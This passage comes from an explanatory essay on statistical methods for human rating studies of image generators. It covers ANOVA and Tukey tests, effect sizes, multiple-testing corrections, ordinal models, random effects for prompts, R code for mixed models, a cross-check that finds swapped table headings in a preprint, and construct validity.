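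The most likely explanation is that the post hoc test ignored which ratings came from the same person. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't report the error variances. With 350 raters, the error variance would be 1.25 in the ANOVA and 1.71 in Tukey's test. The answers to the photograph question have an average variance of about 2.17 within each source. Averaging five questions that correlate at 0.73 multiplies this by 0.78, which gives 1.70. A test that ignored who gave each rating would use about this value, and it is very close to the 1.71 in Tukey's test.

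The p-values are further evidence of this. Nine of the ten pairs have a p-value of exactly 0.0010, the smallest value that older versions of the Python package statsmodels print for Tukey's test. The package's function for this test always treats ratings as independent, even when they came from the same person.

The mistake makes little difference to the conclusions because it made the test too conservative. Intervals from the paired error would extend 0.23 on either side, and all ten pairs would still differ. Sphericity hardly matters for the overall test, since even the harshest correction would leave an F of 173 with 1 and 349 degrees of freedom. It matters more for the pairwise comparisons, because answers about DALL-E 3's images vary far more than answers about the photographs.

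### Effect sizes

With enough raters, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so a study should also report how large the differences are. The simplest measure is the gap in points on the scale. Cohen's d divides that gap by the standard deviation of the ratings. The Tukey intervals imply a standard deviation of 1.31, which puts the photographs 0.33 standard deviations ahead of DALL-E 2 and 1.54 ahead of GLIDE. Some researchers instead divide by the standard deviation of each rater's differences. That would be about 1.58 here and would give 0.27 for the photographs and DALL-E 2, so a paper needs to say which version it uses.

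For several generators together, researchers often report eta-squared, the share of the total variation in scores that lies between generators. Partial eta-squared leaves the raters' strictness out of the total, and readers can calculate it from F:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{F \cdot df_1}{F \cdot df_1 + df_2}$$

Visual Verity's eta-squared is 0.33, with 4 and 1,396 degrees of freedom. Without GLIDE, it would fall to about 0.20, assuming the same error variance, even though the scores of the other four sources wouldn't change. Adding one much worse generator can make the effect size large, so eta-squared is a poor guide to the gap between the two best generators.

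*A Validity Analysis of Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for anatomical illustrations of the head. Four reviewers with anatomical expertise scored 736 pictures from four generators without knowing their source. Eta-squared for aesthetic quality was 0.387, but the scores for Midjourney (3.53) and DALL-E 3 (3.49) did not differ significantly (p = 0.867). Much of the effect comes from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which scored 1.34.

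### Testing each question separately

Some researchers test each item separately instead of testing the composite score. If a generator has no real advantage, five independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Visual Verity's photorealism items correlate at about 0.73, which lowers the chance to roughly 14 percent, still nearly three times the intended 5 percent.

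Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, looked for this problem in papers from a human-robot interaction conference. About 11 percent of the papers with Likert data tested several items bearing on one hypothesis without correction. Where these papers reported p-values, Schrum and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. On average, 40 percent of the results were no longer significant. Some of those results might remain significant under Holm's method, a better and less strict correction.

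Another option is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It suits exploratory studies that test many questions to find leads to follow up. Holm's method is better when one false positive would change the conclusion. A single test of the composite score needs no correction for multiple testing.

### The dispute over ordinal data

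All these tests average the answers. Susan Jamieson objected to this in 2004 because Likert answers are ordinal, meaning that they have an order, but the distances between them are unknown. Jamieson argued that researchers should use medians and rank-based tests instead of means and standard deviations, which are unsuitable for ordinal data.

James Carifio and Rocco Perla replied that this confuses an item with a scale. A single answer is ordinal, but the sum of several related answers takes many values and is much more like a measurement with equal steps. In 2010 Geoff Norman went further, citing decades of research in which ANOVA and similar tests gave nearly correct error rates even for skewed, ordinal data.

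In 2018 Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke showed that comparing average ratings can produce false differences, hide real ones or reverse their direction. They also found that averaging several items doesn't fix this. In the model they used, each rater has a continuous impression of the picture, which four thresholds divide into five answers. Averages can mislead when impressions of one generator vary more than impressions of another.

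For example, suppose the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Impressions of generator A follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Those of generator B have a mean of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 2. The answers would be:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean answer | Mean impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 2% | 22% | 52% | 24% | 3.98 | 4.0 |
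| B | 8% | 10% | 16% | 20% | 46% | 3.85 | 4.3 |

B makes the better impression on average but has the lower mean answer, because raters who love its pictures can't answer above 5, while those who dislike them can answer far below that.

The two sides partly address different questions. Norman's evidence mostly concerns how often a test finds a difference between groups that don't differ. Liddell and Kruschke ask what researchers can infer from the mean answer about an underlying impression, and the reversal depends on assuming that such impressions exist and are normally distributed. A researcher who only wants to know which generator gets higher answers can use the means.

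Both approaches will nearly always lead to the same conclusion when composite scores differ by a full point. The ordinal model is most useful when two generators have close scores but raters disagree much more about one of them, as they do about DALL-E 3 in Visual Verity.

### An audit of common practice

Schrum and colleagues reviewed the psychometric literature and recommended using ANOVA on scales with at least four items but not testing single items. They then checked 110 papers with Likert-type data, published at the conference from 2016 to 2019. Only 3 had both designed their scales and tested them properly. These were some of the faults:

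| Fault | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Didn't check or report a test's assumptions | 56% |
| Had a flaw in the scale's design, such as too few items | 37% |
| Reported means and standard deviations of single items | 31% |
| Used ANOVA, t-tests or similar on single items without checking for skew | 21% |

The figure of 3 in 110 makes the problem look worse than it is, because some of these faults, such as reporting the mean of a single item, wouldn't change any conclusion. Schrum and colleagues say their analysis doesn't refute any paper's findings, and they admit they have made such mistakes themselves.

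Their advice to test the assumptions is also less helpful than looking at the spread of scores for each generator. A formal test will reject normality for almost any set of five-point ratings from 350 raters, even though non-normality has little effect on ANOVA at that sample size. With only twelve raters, a violation could matter, but the test will often miss it.

### Rank-based tests

The Friedman test is the rank-based counterpart of a repeated-measures ANOVA. It ranks the generators within each rater's scores, gives ties their average rank and compares the mean ranks:

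$$Q = \frac{12n}{k(k + 1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar R_j - \frac{k + 1}{2}\right)^2$$

In the example with four raters, generators A, B and C have mean ranks of 2.875, 2 and 1.125 (where 3 is best). The Friedman statistic $Q$ is 6.1. Correcting for ties raises it to 7.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.03, compared with 0.008 from the ANOVA.

The Friedman test uses only the order of each rater's scores, so it doesn't need equal steps between answers and a rater's strictness doesn't affect the result. But it ignores the size of the differences and can't include prompts as a second source of variation.

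*Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education* (Duggan, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it can matter when a test ignores the sizes of the differences between scores. The researchers had six generators each make 50 pictures of each of five hand operations. Three reviewers scored the 1,500 pictures from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the scores with an ideal control set at 10 points. They used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and compares only the ranks.

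DALL-E's pictures of surgery for Dupuytren contracture averaged 6.87, with a standard deviation of 1.35. That is more than three points, or about 16 standard errors, below the control, yet the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.10).

Ranking probably explains this. If there were 50 control scores, they would take the top 50 of 350 ranks. If DALL-E's pictures outscored nearly all the other generators' pictures, they would take the next 50. The gap in mean rank would then be about 50 with a standard error of about 20, which is not significant after a strict correction for 21 pairs. The result would have been the same if DALL-E's pictures had scored 9.9. A one-sample test of whether DALL-E's mean was below 10 would have been more suitable, since the control is a fixed number and not a set of ratings.

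Ordinary rank tests also work poorly when a study has two factors, such as the generator and the type of prompt. A popular solution is the aligned rank transform (ART), which the University of Washington's program *ARTool* carries out. ART removes every effect from the scores except the one being tested, ranks what is left and runs an ANOVA on the ranks. *An Aligned Rank Transform Procedure for Multifactor Contrast Tests* (2021) found that the original method produces too many false positives when researchers compare combinations of factors, and offered a corrected version, ART-C, validated on 72,000 simulated data sets.

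More seriously, ART fails on the kind of data that rating studies collect. *The Aligned Rank Transform and discrete Variables* (Lüpsen, 2016) explains why. Suppose hundreds of people answer 4. To remove the other effects, ART subtracts a slightly different amount from each group's 4s, so one group's might become 0.02 and another's 0.01. It then ranks every 4 in the first group above every 4 in the second, which turns a trivial difference into a large difference in rank.

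In Lüpsen's example with only two possible answers, ordinary ANOVA gave p-values of 0.63 and 0.15 for the two factors, while the aligned rank transform (ART) gave 0.037 and 0.019. In the simulations, ART's false-positive rate rose to 20 percent or more as groups grew. Lüpsen advises against ART when groups average more than ten observations, as they do in most image studies.

Tsandilas and Casiez reached the same conclusion in *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, using simulated ratings on scales with 5, 7 and 11 levels. In one example, they drew five-point ratings from a population with no effects, but ART found two significant effects (p = 0.0011 and 0.00016). For the same two effects, ANOVA gave p-values of 0.93 and 0.18, and the Friedman test gave 0.83 and 0.24. Tsandilas and Casiez recommend abandoning ART and prioritising linear models and their generalisations.

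They also warn about interactions, where one factor's effect depends on another. Even if B leads A by the same amount in raters' underlying impressions on easy and hard prompts, its lead in average answers can look smaller on the easy ones, because both generators score near the top of the scale there. A significant interaction in raw scores is therefore not enough to show that a generator is "especially good at hard prompts".

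### Why prompts need a random effect

The tests so far treat the raters as a sample from a larger population but the prompts as the only ones that matter. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised the same practice in research on language. Experimenters tested a few dozen words on many people and drew conclusions about words in general, although other words might have given a different result. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny made the same argument about social psychology in 2012 and recommended models that treat both the participants and the stimuli as samples.

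A rating study can model prompts with a random effect. The interaction between prompt and generator matters most. A prompt that is hard for every generator lowers all their scores, so it has little effect on the comparison. But a prompt that happens to suit generator A will lead the study to overestimate A.

Suppose 350 raters each score both generators, and the study uses 20 prompts. Ratings of the same generator and prompt have a standard deviation of 1.3, and two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.3. These values are close to the ones that Visual Verity's photorealism statistics imply. Suppose also that each generator's true score on a prompt departs from what its average and the prompt's difficulty would predict, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference between the generators is then

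$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1.3^2 \times (1 - 0.3)}{350} + \frac{2 \times 0.5^2}{20}} = \sqrt{0.0068 + 0.0250} = 0.18$$

A test that ignores the prompts uses only the first term and gives a standard error of 0.08. A gap of 0.34 would then seem clearly significant at 4.1 standard errors, but it is really 1.9 standard errors, which isn't significant. If the generators were equally good over all possible prompts, the faulty test would find a significant difference about 37 percent of the time.

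| Raters | Prompts | Standard error | A gap of 0.34, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 20, ignored as a sample | 0.08 | 4.1 |
| 350 | 20 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| 1,400 | 20 | 0.16 | 2.1 |
| 350 | 80 | 0.11 | 3.0 |

Quadrupling the prompts helps much more than quadrupling the raters, which makes little difference. If Visual Verity's prompts varied as much as in this example, a photorealism gap would have to be about 0.5 to pass Tukey's test. Eight of the ten pairs would still pass, all except DALL-E 2 versus the photographs and DALL-E 2 versus Stable Diffusion. The true variation could be larger or smaller, and estimating it would require the scores for each prompt.

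The hand-surgery study is a real example, because it has many pictures but only five prompts. Duggan and colleagues publish separate means for each operation, so a reader can compare DALL-E with Gemini both ways:

| Operation | DALL-E | Gemini | DALL-E's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpal tunnel syndrome | 4.99 | 4.07 | 0.92 |
| Dupuytren contracture | 6.87 | 3.36 | 3.51 |
| Trigger finger | 5.38 | 3.69 | 1.69 |
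| Thumb arthritis | 6.01 | 5.81 | 0.20 |
| De Quervain tenosynovitis | 5.47 | 4.53 | 0.94 |

DALL-E's average lead is 1.45 points. If the pictures are treated as the sample, the standard error is about 0.10 and the lead is 15 standard errors. If the five operations are treated as the sample, the standard error is 0.57 and the lead is 2.6 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.06. DALL-E clearly did better on these five operations, but five are too few to be sure about hand surgery in general. Making 50 pictures of each operation added little information, especially since the researchers saw little variation among them.

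The craniofacial study has a broader sample, with 58 planned prompts and four pictures per prompt from each generator. Midjourney and DALL-E 3 nearly tie in aesthetic quality overall, but the gap between them varies by kind of prompt. Midjourney leads by 0.23 on bones (4.27 to 4.04) and trails by 0.51 on nerves (2.56 to 3.07), so researchers who used only bone prompts could have concluded that Midjourney was better.

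Gemini often failed to produce human faces, and the number of pictures fell from a planned 928 to 736. The published means and standard deviations reproduce the eta-squared of 0.387 if all four generators have the same number of scores. If all the missing pictures were Gemini's, leaving it with only 40, eta-squared would be about 0.45. So Haider and colleagues may have dropped the same prompts for every generator, or counted the failures as low scores. Gemini's average would cover only pictures it produced in the first case, but would also include its failures in the second.

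### When an ANOVA finds nothing

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, studied beauty standards in generated pictures of people. They gave each of 300 prompts to two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, both directly and after a language model had expanded it, which produced 1,200 pictures. Sixty women and non-binary people answered eight questions about the pictures, with three raters per picture.

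A two-way ANOVA for each question tested the effects of the generator, the procedure and their interaction, for 24 tests in total. None was significant. The smallest p-value was 0.059 before the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and 0.932 after it.

A high p-value alone doesn't show that two generators are equal, because a small study might miss a real difference. With 3,600 ratings split evenly, the difference between two means is $2\sqrt{SS/3600}$, where $SS$ is the effect's sum of squares. The largest difference between the generators or the procedures on any question was therefore about 0.09 points, on answer scales with at least five steps. Such a small difference is much stronger evidence of similar scores than the p-values. It is also surprising for two different generators, so it would be sensible to check that each rating is labelled with the right generator.

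A second ANOVA did show differences by the gender named in the prompt and by whether the prompt's description was positive, negative or neutral. For example, gender affected how old the person looked (F = 14.1), and the tone of the description affected how sexualised the picture seemed (F = 11.1).

These positive results are less secure than the null ones. Every prompt went to both generators, so differences between prompts largely cancel out when the generators are compared. But gender and tone are properties of the prompt, so comparing genders or tones means comparing different prompts. The published sums of squares suggest that the analysis treated all 3,600 ratings as independent, although each prompt received twelve of them.

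If ratings of the same prompt correlated at 0.2, the true variance of the means would be $1 + 11 \times 0.2 = 3.2$ times what the test assumed. The two F ratios would fall to about 4.4 and 3.5, still above the significance threshold of about 3.0. The F ratio for the effect of gender on skin tone would fall from 3.5 to 1.1, and the effect would no longer be significant. The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, but a model with a random effect for prompts would estimate the actual value.

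### A model to copy

A linear mixed model handles raters and prompts together. For rater $r$, prompt $p$ and generator $g$, the composite score is

$$y_{rpg} = \mu + \gamma_g + u_r + v_p + w_{pg} + e_{rpg}$$

The $\gamma_g$ are the differences between generators, which the study wants to estimate. The next three terms are random effects for the rater's strictness, the prompt's difficulty and how well the prompt suits the generator, and $e_{rpg}$ is everything else. In the statistics program R, with one row per composite score and with raters, prompts and generators stored as factors:

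```r
library(lme4)
library(emmeans)

d$cell <- interaction(d$prompt, d$generator, drop = TRUE)

m <- lmer(score ~ generator + (1 | rater) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | cell),
          data = d)

summary(pairs(emmeans(m, ~ generator), adjust = "tukey"), infer = TRUE)
```

The last line prints every pairwise difference with Tukey's correction, an interval and a p-value. The model should also include `(1 | image)` if each generator made several pictures per prompt, and `(1 | rater:generator)` if each rater judged several pictures from every generator. The second term accounts for raters who prefer one generator's style.

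For close results, an ordinal version can check whether the conclusion depends on equal steps between answers. It works on the separate answers, so the data need one row per question, and `answer` has to be an ordered factor. The column `viewing` identifies one rater's look at one picture, because answers from the same look are related:

```r
library(ordinal)

o <- clmm(answer ~ generator + item + (1 | rater) + (1 | prompt) +
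            (1 | cell) + (1 | viewing),
          data = long, link = "probit")
```

This model estimates the thresholds between the answers but assumes that impressions vary equally for every generator. When impressions vary much more for one generator than for another, the R package brms can fit the same model with a separate spread for each generator.

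## Checking a study's tables against each other

Without the raw data, a reader can't refit a model but can still check whether a paper's numbers agree. The same answers usually appear several times, as percentages, means and differences between means, and again in the text, so a mistake in one place tends to conflict with the others. In Visual Verity's preprint, this check shows that two of the three post hoc tables have swapped headings. Swapping them back changes which differences are significant.

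### The procedure

1. Look for the latest version of the paper, and take the numbers from the pages of the PDF, because copied or converted text can contain errors.
2. Rebuild the means from the percentages, by weighting each option's value by its share of the answers, and average the questions in each construct.
3. Subtract the means to get the difference for every pair, and compare the results with the post hoc table. Start with the signs, which take only a moment.
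4. Check the post hoc table against itself. Each difference should lie in the middle of its confidence interval, and p should be below 0.05 only when the interval excludes zero.
5. Compare the claims in the text with the tables.

Rounding explains small mismatches. Differences calculated from two-decimal means can be off by 0.01. Rounding percentages to whole numbers typically shifts a composite of four or five questions by about 0.01, and sometimes by 0.02.

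The fourth step can also repair a garbled number. In one text conversion of the preprint, the photorealism gap between the photographs and DALL-E 3 appears as "1131". The gap must be −1.31, because that is the midpoint of its confidence interval (−1.58 to −1.04) and the difference between the means (2.75 − 4.06).

### Rebuilding the means

DALL-E 2's percentages give means of 4.12, 4.10, 3.70 and 3.73 on the four image quality questions. Their average is 3.91, which matches the published score. Fourteen of Visual Verity's fifteen composites are within about 0.02 of the values calculated from the percentages.

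The exception is GLIDE's photorealism score. The composite calculated from the percentages is 2.17, but the published one is 2.04. The discrepancy probably comes from the question about whether raters can "easily imagine seeing this image in the real world". On the other questions, GLIDE's share of answers rises from "neither" to "somewhat disagree" to "strongly disagree", but on this one the three percentages are in a different order. Putting them in the usual order lowers the question's mean by about 0.55 and the composite to 2.06, and rounding can explain the remaining difference.

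The post hoc table supports the published composite. GLIDE scores 2.02 below the photographs, 1.58 below DALL-E 2, 0.71 below DALL-E 3 and 1.26 below Stable Diffusion. Subtracting each gap from the corresponding mean gives GLIDE a mean of 2.04 or 2.05. The percentages are therefore probably a misprint, which doesn't affect the comparison of generators.

The same method can check Stable Diffusion's percentages for colour, which are identical to those for sharpness. The mean for colour must be about 3.95, give or take 0.1, to produce the published quality composite of 3.73, and the printed percentages give 3.94. Even if someone copied the wrong column, the correct mean can't be very different.

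### Two tables with exchanged headings

Aziz and colleagues list each difference as the second source's mean minus the first's, so a negative number means that the first source scored higher. The photorealism table fits the published means. The table headed "Image Quality" doesn't:

| Photographs compared with | Difference in the table headed "Image Quality" | Difference between quality means | Difference between alignment means |
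|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | −0.96 | +0.34 | −0.96 |
| DALL-E 3 | −0.42 | +0.41 | −0.42 |
| GLIDE | −2.04 | −1.47 | −2.04 |
| Stable Diffusion | −0.85 | +0.16 | −0.85 |

For the same four comparisons, the table headed "Text-Image Alignment" lists 0.34, 0.41, −1.46 and 0.16, which match the differences between the quality means. Across both tables, all twenty differences match the means for the other table's heading to within 0.01. Under the printed headings, every one is off by at least 0.18, and eight have the wrong sign.

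The two post hoc tables seem to have the wrong headings. The means appear to be in the right place, because the percentages for sharpness, colour, satisfaction and resolution reproduce the quality means, and the percentages for the caption questions reproduce the alignment means. The differences within each post hoc table also add up, which suggests that the tables are intact and don't contain a series of typing errors. In the table headed "Image Quality", for example, the two DALL-E rows imply that DALL-E 3 leads DALL-E 2 by 0.96 − 0.42 = 0.54, and the table lists the same difference.

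The researchers' discussion of alignment repeats the mistake, so text conversion didn't cause it either. The discussion gives the gap between the photographs and GLIDE as −1.46, which is the quality gap, instead of the alignment gap of −2.04.

### What changes

Under the printed headings, the photographs significantly beat every generator on image quality, and both versions of DALL-E match the captions significantly better than the photographs those captions describe. Exchanging the headings gives:

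| Pair | Leader in quality | p | Leader in alignment | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 by 0.34 | 0.001 | Photographs by 0.96 | 0.001 |
| Photographs, DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 by 0.41 | 0.001 | Photographs by 0.42 | 0.001 |
| Photographs, Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion by 0.16 | 0.32 | Photographs by 0.85 | 0.001 |
| DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 by 0.07 | 0.90 | DALL-E 3 by 0.54 | 0.001 |
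| DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 2 by 0.18 | 0.21 | Stable Diffusion by 0.11 | 0.73 |
| DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 3 by 0.25 | 0.02 | DALL-E 3 by 0.43 | 0.001 |

GLIDE trails every other source significantly on both constructs.

Stable Diffusion's lead over the photographs in quality is not significant, and neither is DALL-E 3's lead over DALL-E 2. This doesn't show that either pair is equal, because the confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.39 for the first lead and from −0.16 to 0.30 for the second.

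The post hoc tests seem not to have paired the ratings by rater, but pairing them wouldn't make these two results significant. The paper gives F ratios of 180.2 for quality and 203.9 for alignment, and we can't tell from the tables whether these are under the wrong headings too. Using the error variance implied by either ratio, a quality gap would still have to exceed about 0.21 to be significant. Swapping the ratios wouldn't change the outcome of the overall tests, because both are so large.

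### Comparing the text with the tables

The exchanged headings explain some of the contradictions in the researchers' discussion:

| Claim in the text | Result with the headings exchanged |
|---|---|
| People typically rated photographs higher in quality than AI-generated pictures | Three of the four generators have higher means, two of them significantly |
| DALL-E 3 scored significantly higher in quality than every other generator | Its lead over DALL-E 2 is not significant |
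| DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 did not differ significantly in quality | Correct |
| Stable Diffusion's pictures were better in quality than photographs | The lead is not significant |
| DALL-E 3 was slightly better than DALL-E 2 in alignment | It led by 0.54, a significant difference |

The second and third claims in the list contradict each other. The second matches the table with its printed heading, and the third matches it with the corrected heading, so the researchers may have used different versions of their results.

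The text also swaps two values of Cronbach's alpha. It gives 0.952 for image quality and 0.94 for alignment, but the table has the reverse. The validation tables list alignment before quality, while the text lists quality first. This difference in order could have caused the mix-up, and perhaps the one in the post hoc tables, though that is a guess.

The paper's text also contains mistakes unrelated to the headings. The discussion of quality ends by saying that people consistently rated DALL-E 3's pictures as more realistic than the photographs and the other generators' pictures, but DALL-E 3 came fourth of five in photorealism. Elsewhere, the text places the photographs third in image quality, when they came fourth. The abstract says the photographs had lower colour saturation than the AI-generated images, but their saturation wasn't lower than that of Stable Diffusion's images.

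### Which conclusions survive

The photographs still lead every generator in photorealism and alignment, and GLIDE is still last on all three constructs. DALL-E 3 is still the best generator for alignment, where its improvement over DALL-E 2 is clearer than the text suggests. The evidence that it improved on DALL-E 2 in quality is weak.

The abstract's claim that AI models led in image quality is too broad, because only the two versions of DALL-E scored significantly higher than the photographs. Their leads of 0.34 and 0.41 would not be significant if scores varied between prompts as much as in the earlier example of a random effect for prompts. The same is true of the photographs' 0.42 lead over DALL-E 3 in alignment.

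Aziz and colleagues posted the preprint on 22 August 2024 and revised it on 1 September. The revised version, the latest on the preprint's record, contains the swapped headings. Anyone citing the pairwise results should check them against the 2025 journal version, *Towards a unified evaluation framework*, or rerun the tests on the data, which the journal version describes as public.

### Means that can't exist

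Comparing tables can't detect an error that appears in all of them. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a check that needs only a mean and a sample size. GRIM stands for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means. If every answer is a whole number, the total is also a whole number, so only certain means are possible. For example, 28 people can't have a mean of 5.19 on one question, because a total of 145 gives 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21.

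Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles and could test 71 of them. In 36, at least one mean appeared impossible. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received data or enough details for nine. They confirmed a reporting error in all nine. The causes included misreported sample sizes, missing answers and a spreadsheet formula that selected the wrong cells. An impossible mean is therefore a reason to ask for the data, but not proof of fraud.

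For a composite, the number of people has to be multiplied by the number of questions. If $N$ people answer $L$ questions and the paper prints $D$ decimal places, the test can find impossible means only when

$$N \times L < 10^D$$

A five-question scale answered by 25 people produces 125 answers, which is too many for GRIM to check a mean reported to two decimals. Visual Verity's photorealism composites each combine about 1,750 answers, so GRIM could check them only if the paper reported four decimals. GRIM also can't detect swapped headings, because every number in those tables could be a genuine result.

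A checker who forgets that a score combines several questions can make false accusations. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated the attractiveness scores as single ratings and judged several of the means impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, and the larger number of answers made some of those means possible. Brown and Heathers made a similar mistake with one of the articles they checked.

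A missing zero can also change the result. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if the researchers rounded to one decimal, but 3.40 is not. The R package scrutiny can run the GRIM test on one mean or a whole table. It takes each mean as text, as in `grim("3.40", 16)`, to keep the final zero.

GRIM becomes useful for image studies when researchers publish a score for each picture. With 17 raters and five questions, a picture's photorealism score would be the mean of 85 answers, and about 15 percent of random errors would produce an impossible mean. Percentages with one decimal would be easier to check. With 350 raters, only about 350 of the thousand values from 0.0 to 99.9 are possible, so GRIM would detect roughly 65 percent of random errors. GRIM can't test the whole-number percentages in Visual Verity.

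## Whether the scores measure what they claim to

Correcting Visual Verity's tables makes its numbers consistent, but its photorealism score could still measure something other than photorealism. In 1989 Samuel Messick argued that validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of the scores. Psychologists had once called a test valid for whatever its scores predicted. Under Messick's definition, a questionnaire isn't valid in itself, because the same image quality score could be good evidence about how small pictures look in a survey but poor evidence about which generator a magazine should use.

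*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises the two main threats to validity that Messick named. One is construct under-representation, where a test leaves out part of what it should measure. Visual Verity's quality score, without its question about flaws, is an example. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend on something the test isn't meant to measure, such as how attractive a face is.

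### From an answer to a decision

Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, treats validation as an argument with several steps, each of which needs its own evidence. Applied to DALL-E 2's photorealism score of 3.63, the steps are:

| Step | Claim | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The average reflects how real these 20 pictures looked to these raters | Raters judged whether the scene was plausible |
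| Generalisation | Other raters and captions would give a similar score | Twenty captions are too few |
| Extrapolation | The pictures would look as real outside the survey | Users see them larger and without a questionnaire |
| Decision | A publisher who wants realistic pictures should prefer DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 | The publisher may care more about accuracy |

Recruiting 10,000 more raters would help only with the second step. Factor analysis mostly concerns the first.

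Researchers often skip the third step. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, is designed to have five trained raters score how well 100 generated images, and plain-text versions of the same requests, would serve a harmful purpose. The paper warns that a higher score for the images doesn't by itself establish that they would deceive more people. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) tests this step for a set of medical exam questions by checking whether success on them carries over to cases from real patient records. A similar test for image ratings would check whether they predict which pictures users keep.

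The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds instead that a score measures something only if that thing exists and causes the score. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes the dispute. Borsboom and others object that Messick's approach makes validity so broad that it is hard to say where anyone has established it. Its defenders can reply that people have to justify their use of a score whether or not the construct is "real".

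The causal view suggests changing a picture to see whether the ratings change with it. *ScoreDial* (2026) describes a method for setting a visual attribute, such as how translucent a bar of soap looks, to a requested level. Fifteen raters scored 40 pictures made at five levels, without knowing each picture's level. The rank correlation between their mean ratings and the requested level was 0.86 for soap and 0.83 for how slip-resistant a tyre looked. The method learned from earlier human ratings, so these results show that new raters see the attribute in much the same way as the earlier ones. They don't show whether the tyre would grip.

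The experiment tested a generator, but the design would also work for testing a questionnaire. If researchers blur a photograph in small steps, raters should agree less and less that it is "clear and sharp", but almost as much as before that it matches its caption. If both ratings fall together, raters are probably reporting a general impression.

Factor analysis can't replace such an experiment, because it doesn't show what a factor represents. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the "capabilities" researchers extract from language models' test results are often proxies for model size. A factor that researchers name "image quality" could likewise mostly reflect each generator's age.

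### Ratings and comparisons of the same paintings

Agreement with a different measure of the same quality can also be evidence of validity. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five assigned to each of three kinds of painting. The specialists first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities, choosing the better one or a tie. Each specialist saw 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs.

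| | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 108 hours | 7 hours |
| Judgements | 45,900 | 3,750 |
| Agreement among specialists' rankings (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings by two halves of a panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Good, medium and poor paintings put in the right order | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Comparisons gave more consistent rankings than ratings did. One reason is that specialists used the rating scale differently from one another, although they had all seen reference paintings for each level. The specialists' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and 1s and 5s made up 10 to 81 percent of each specialist's ratings.

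This seems to contradict Wiles and colleagues, whose raters agreed least when comparing pictures side by side, but they were comparing agreement about single pictures with agreement about pairs. Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test by also converting each specialist's ratings into implied choices between the same pairs. Agreement beyond chance was 0.373 for the real comparisons and 0.306 for the implied ones. Part of the remaining gap may come from ties, since fifty paintings have to share five ratings. The specialists also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

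The comparisons' advantage is small for the time they took. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the correlation between half-panels from 0.757 to 0.836 takes about

$$\frac{0.836/(1 - 0.836)}{0.757/(1 - 0.757)} = 1.6$$

times as many raters. Eight specialists per kind of painting, instead of five, could therefore have produced rankings about as stable from ratings alone, in under 12 hours. This is an estimate, because the formula assumes that additional specialists would resemble the first five. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons keep their advantage when the number of judgements is equal, but ranking many pictures takes far more comparisons than ratings. A hundred pictures make 4,950 pairs.

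Ratings also provided something that the comparisons couldn't, which is a scale with a meaning. To combine the two, the researchers chose a few paintings rated 2, 3 or 4 on which specialists agreed closely, and used them as anchors. They then converted each painting's position in the ranking, $q$, into a score

$$s = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq + b)}}$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the anchors. Two methods of ranking the paintings gave final scores that differed by 0.16 points on average with the anchors and 0.28 without them. The closer match isn't independent evidence that the scores are right, because both methods used the same anchors and comparisons.

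If the specialists share a taste that other people don't, it will affect both their ratings and their comparisons. None of the tests used AI-generated pictures, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary viewers judging a generator's output. It still seems that comparisons can separate two close generators, but that ratings are needed to tell whether either is good enough.

### Realism ratings and telling pictures apart

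Researchers can also measure photorealism with questions that have right and wrong answers, because they know which pictures came from a camera. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, define photorealism by how well people can tell generated pictures from real ones. They avoid asking whether a picture is photorealistic because the answers are subjective and participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear.

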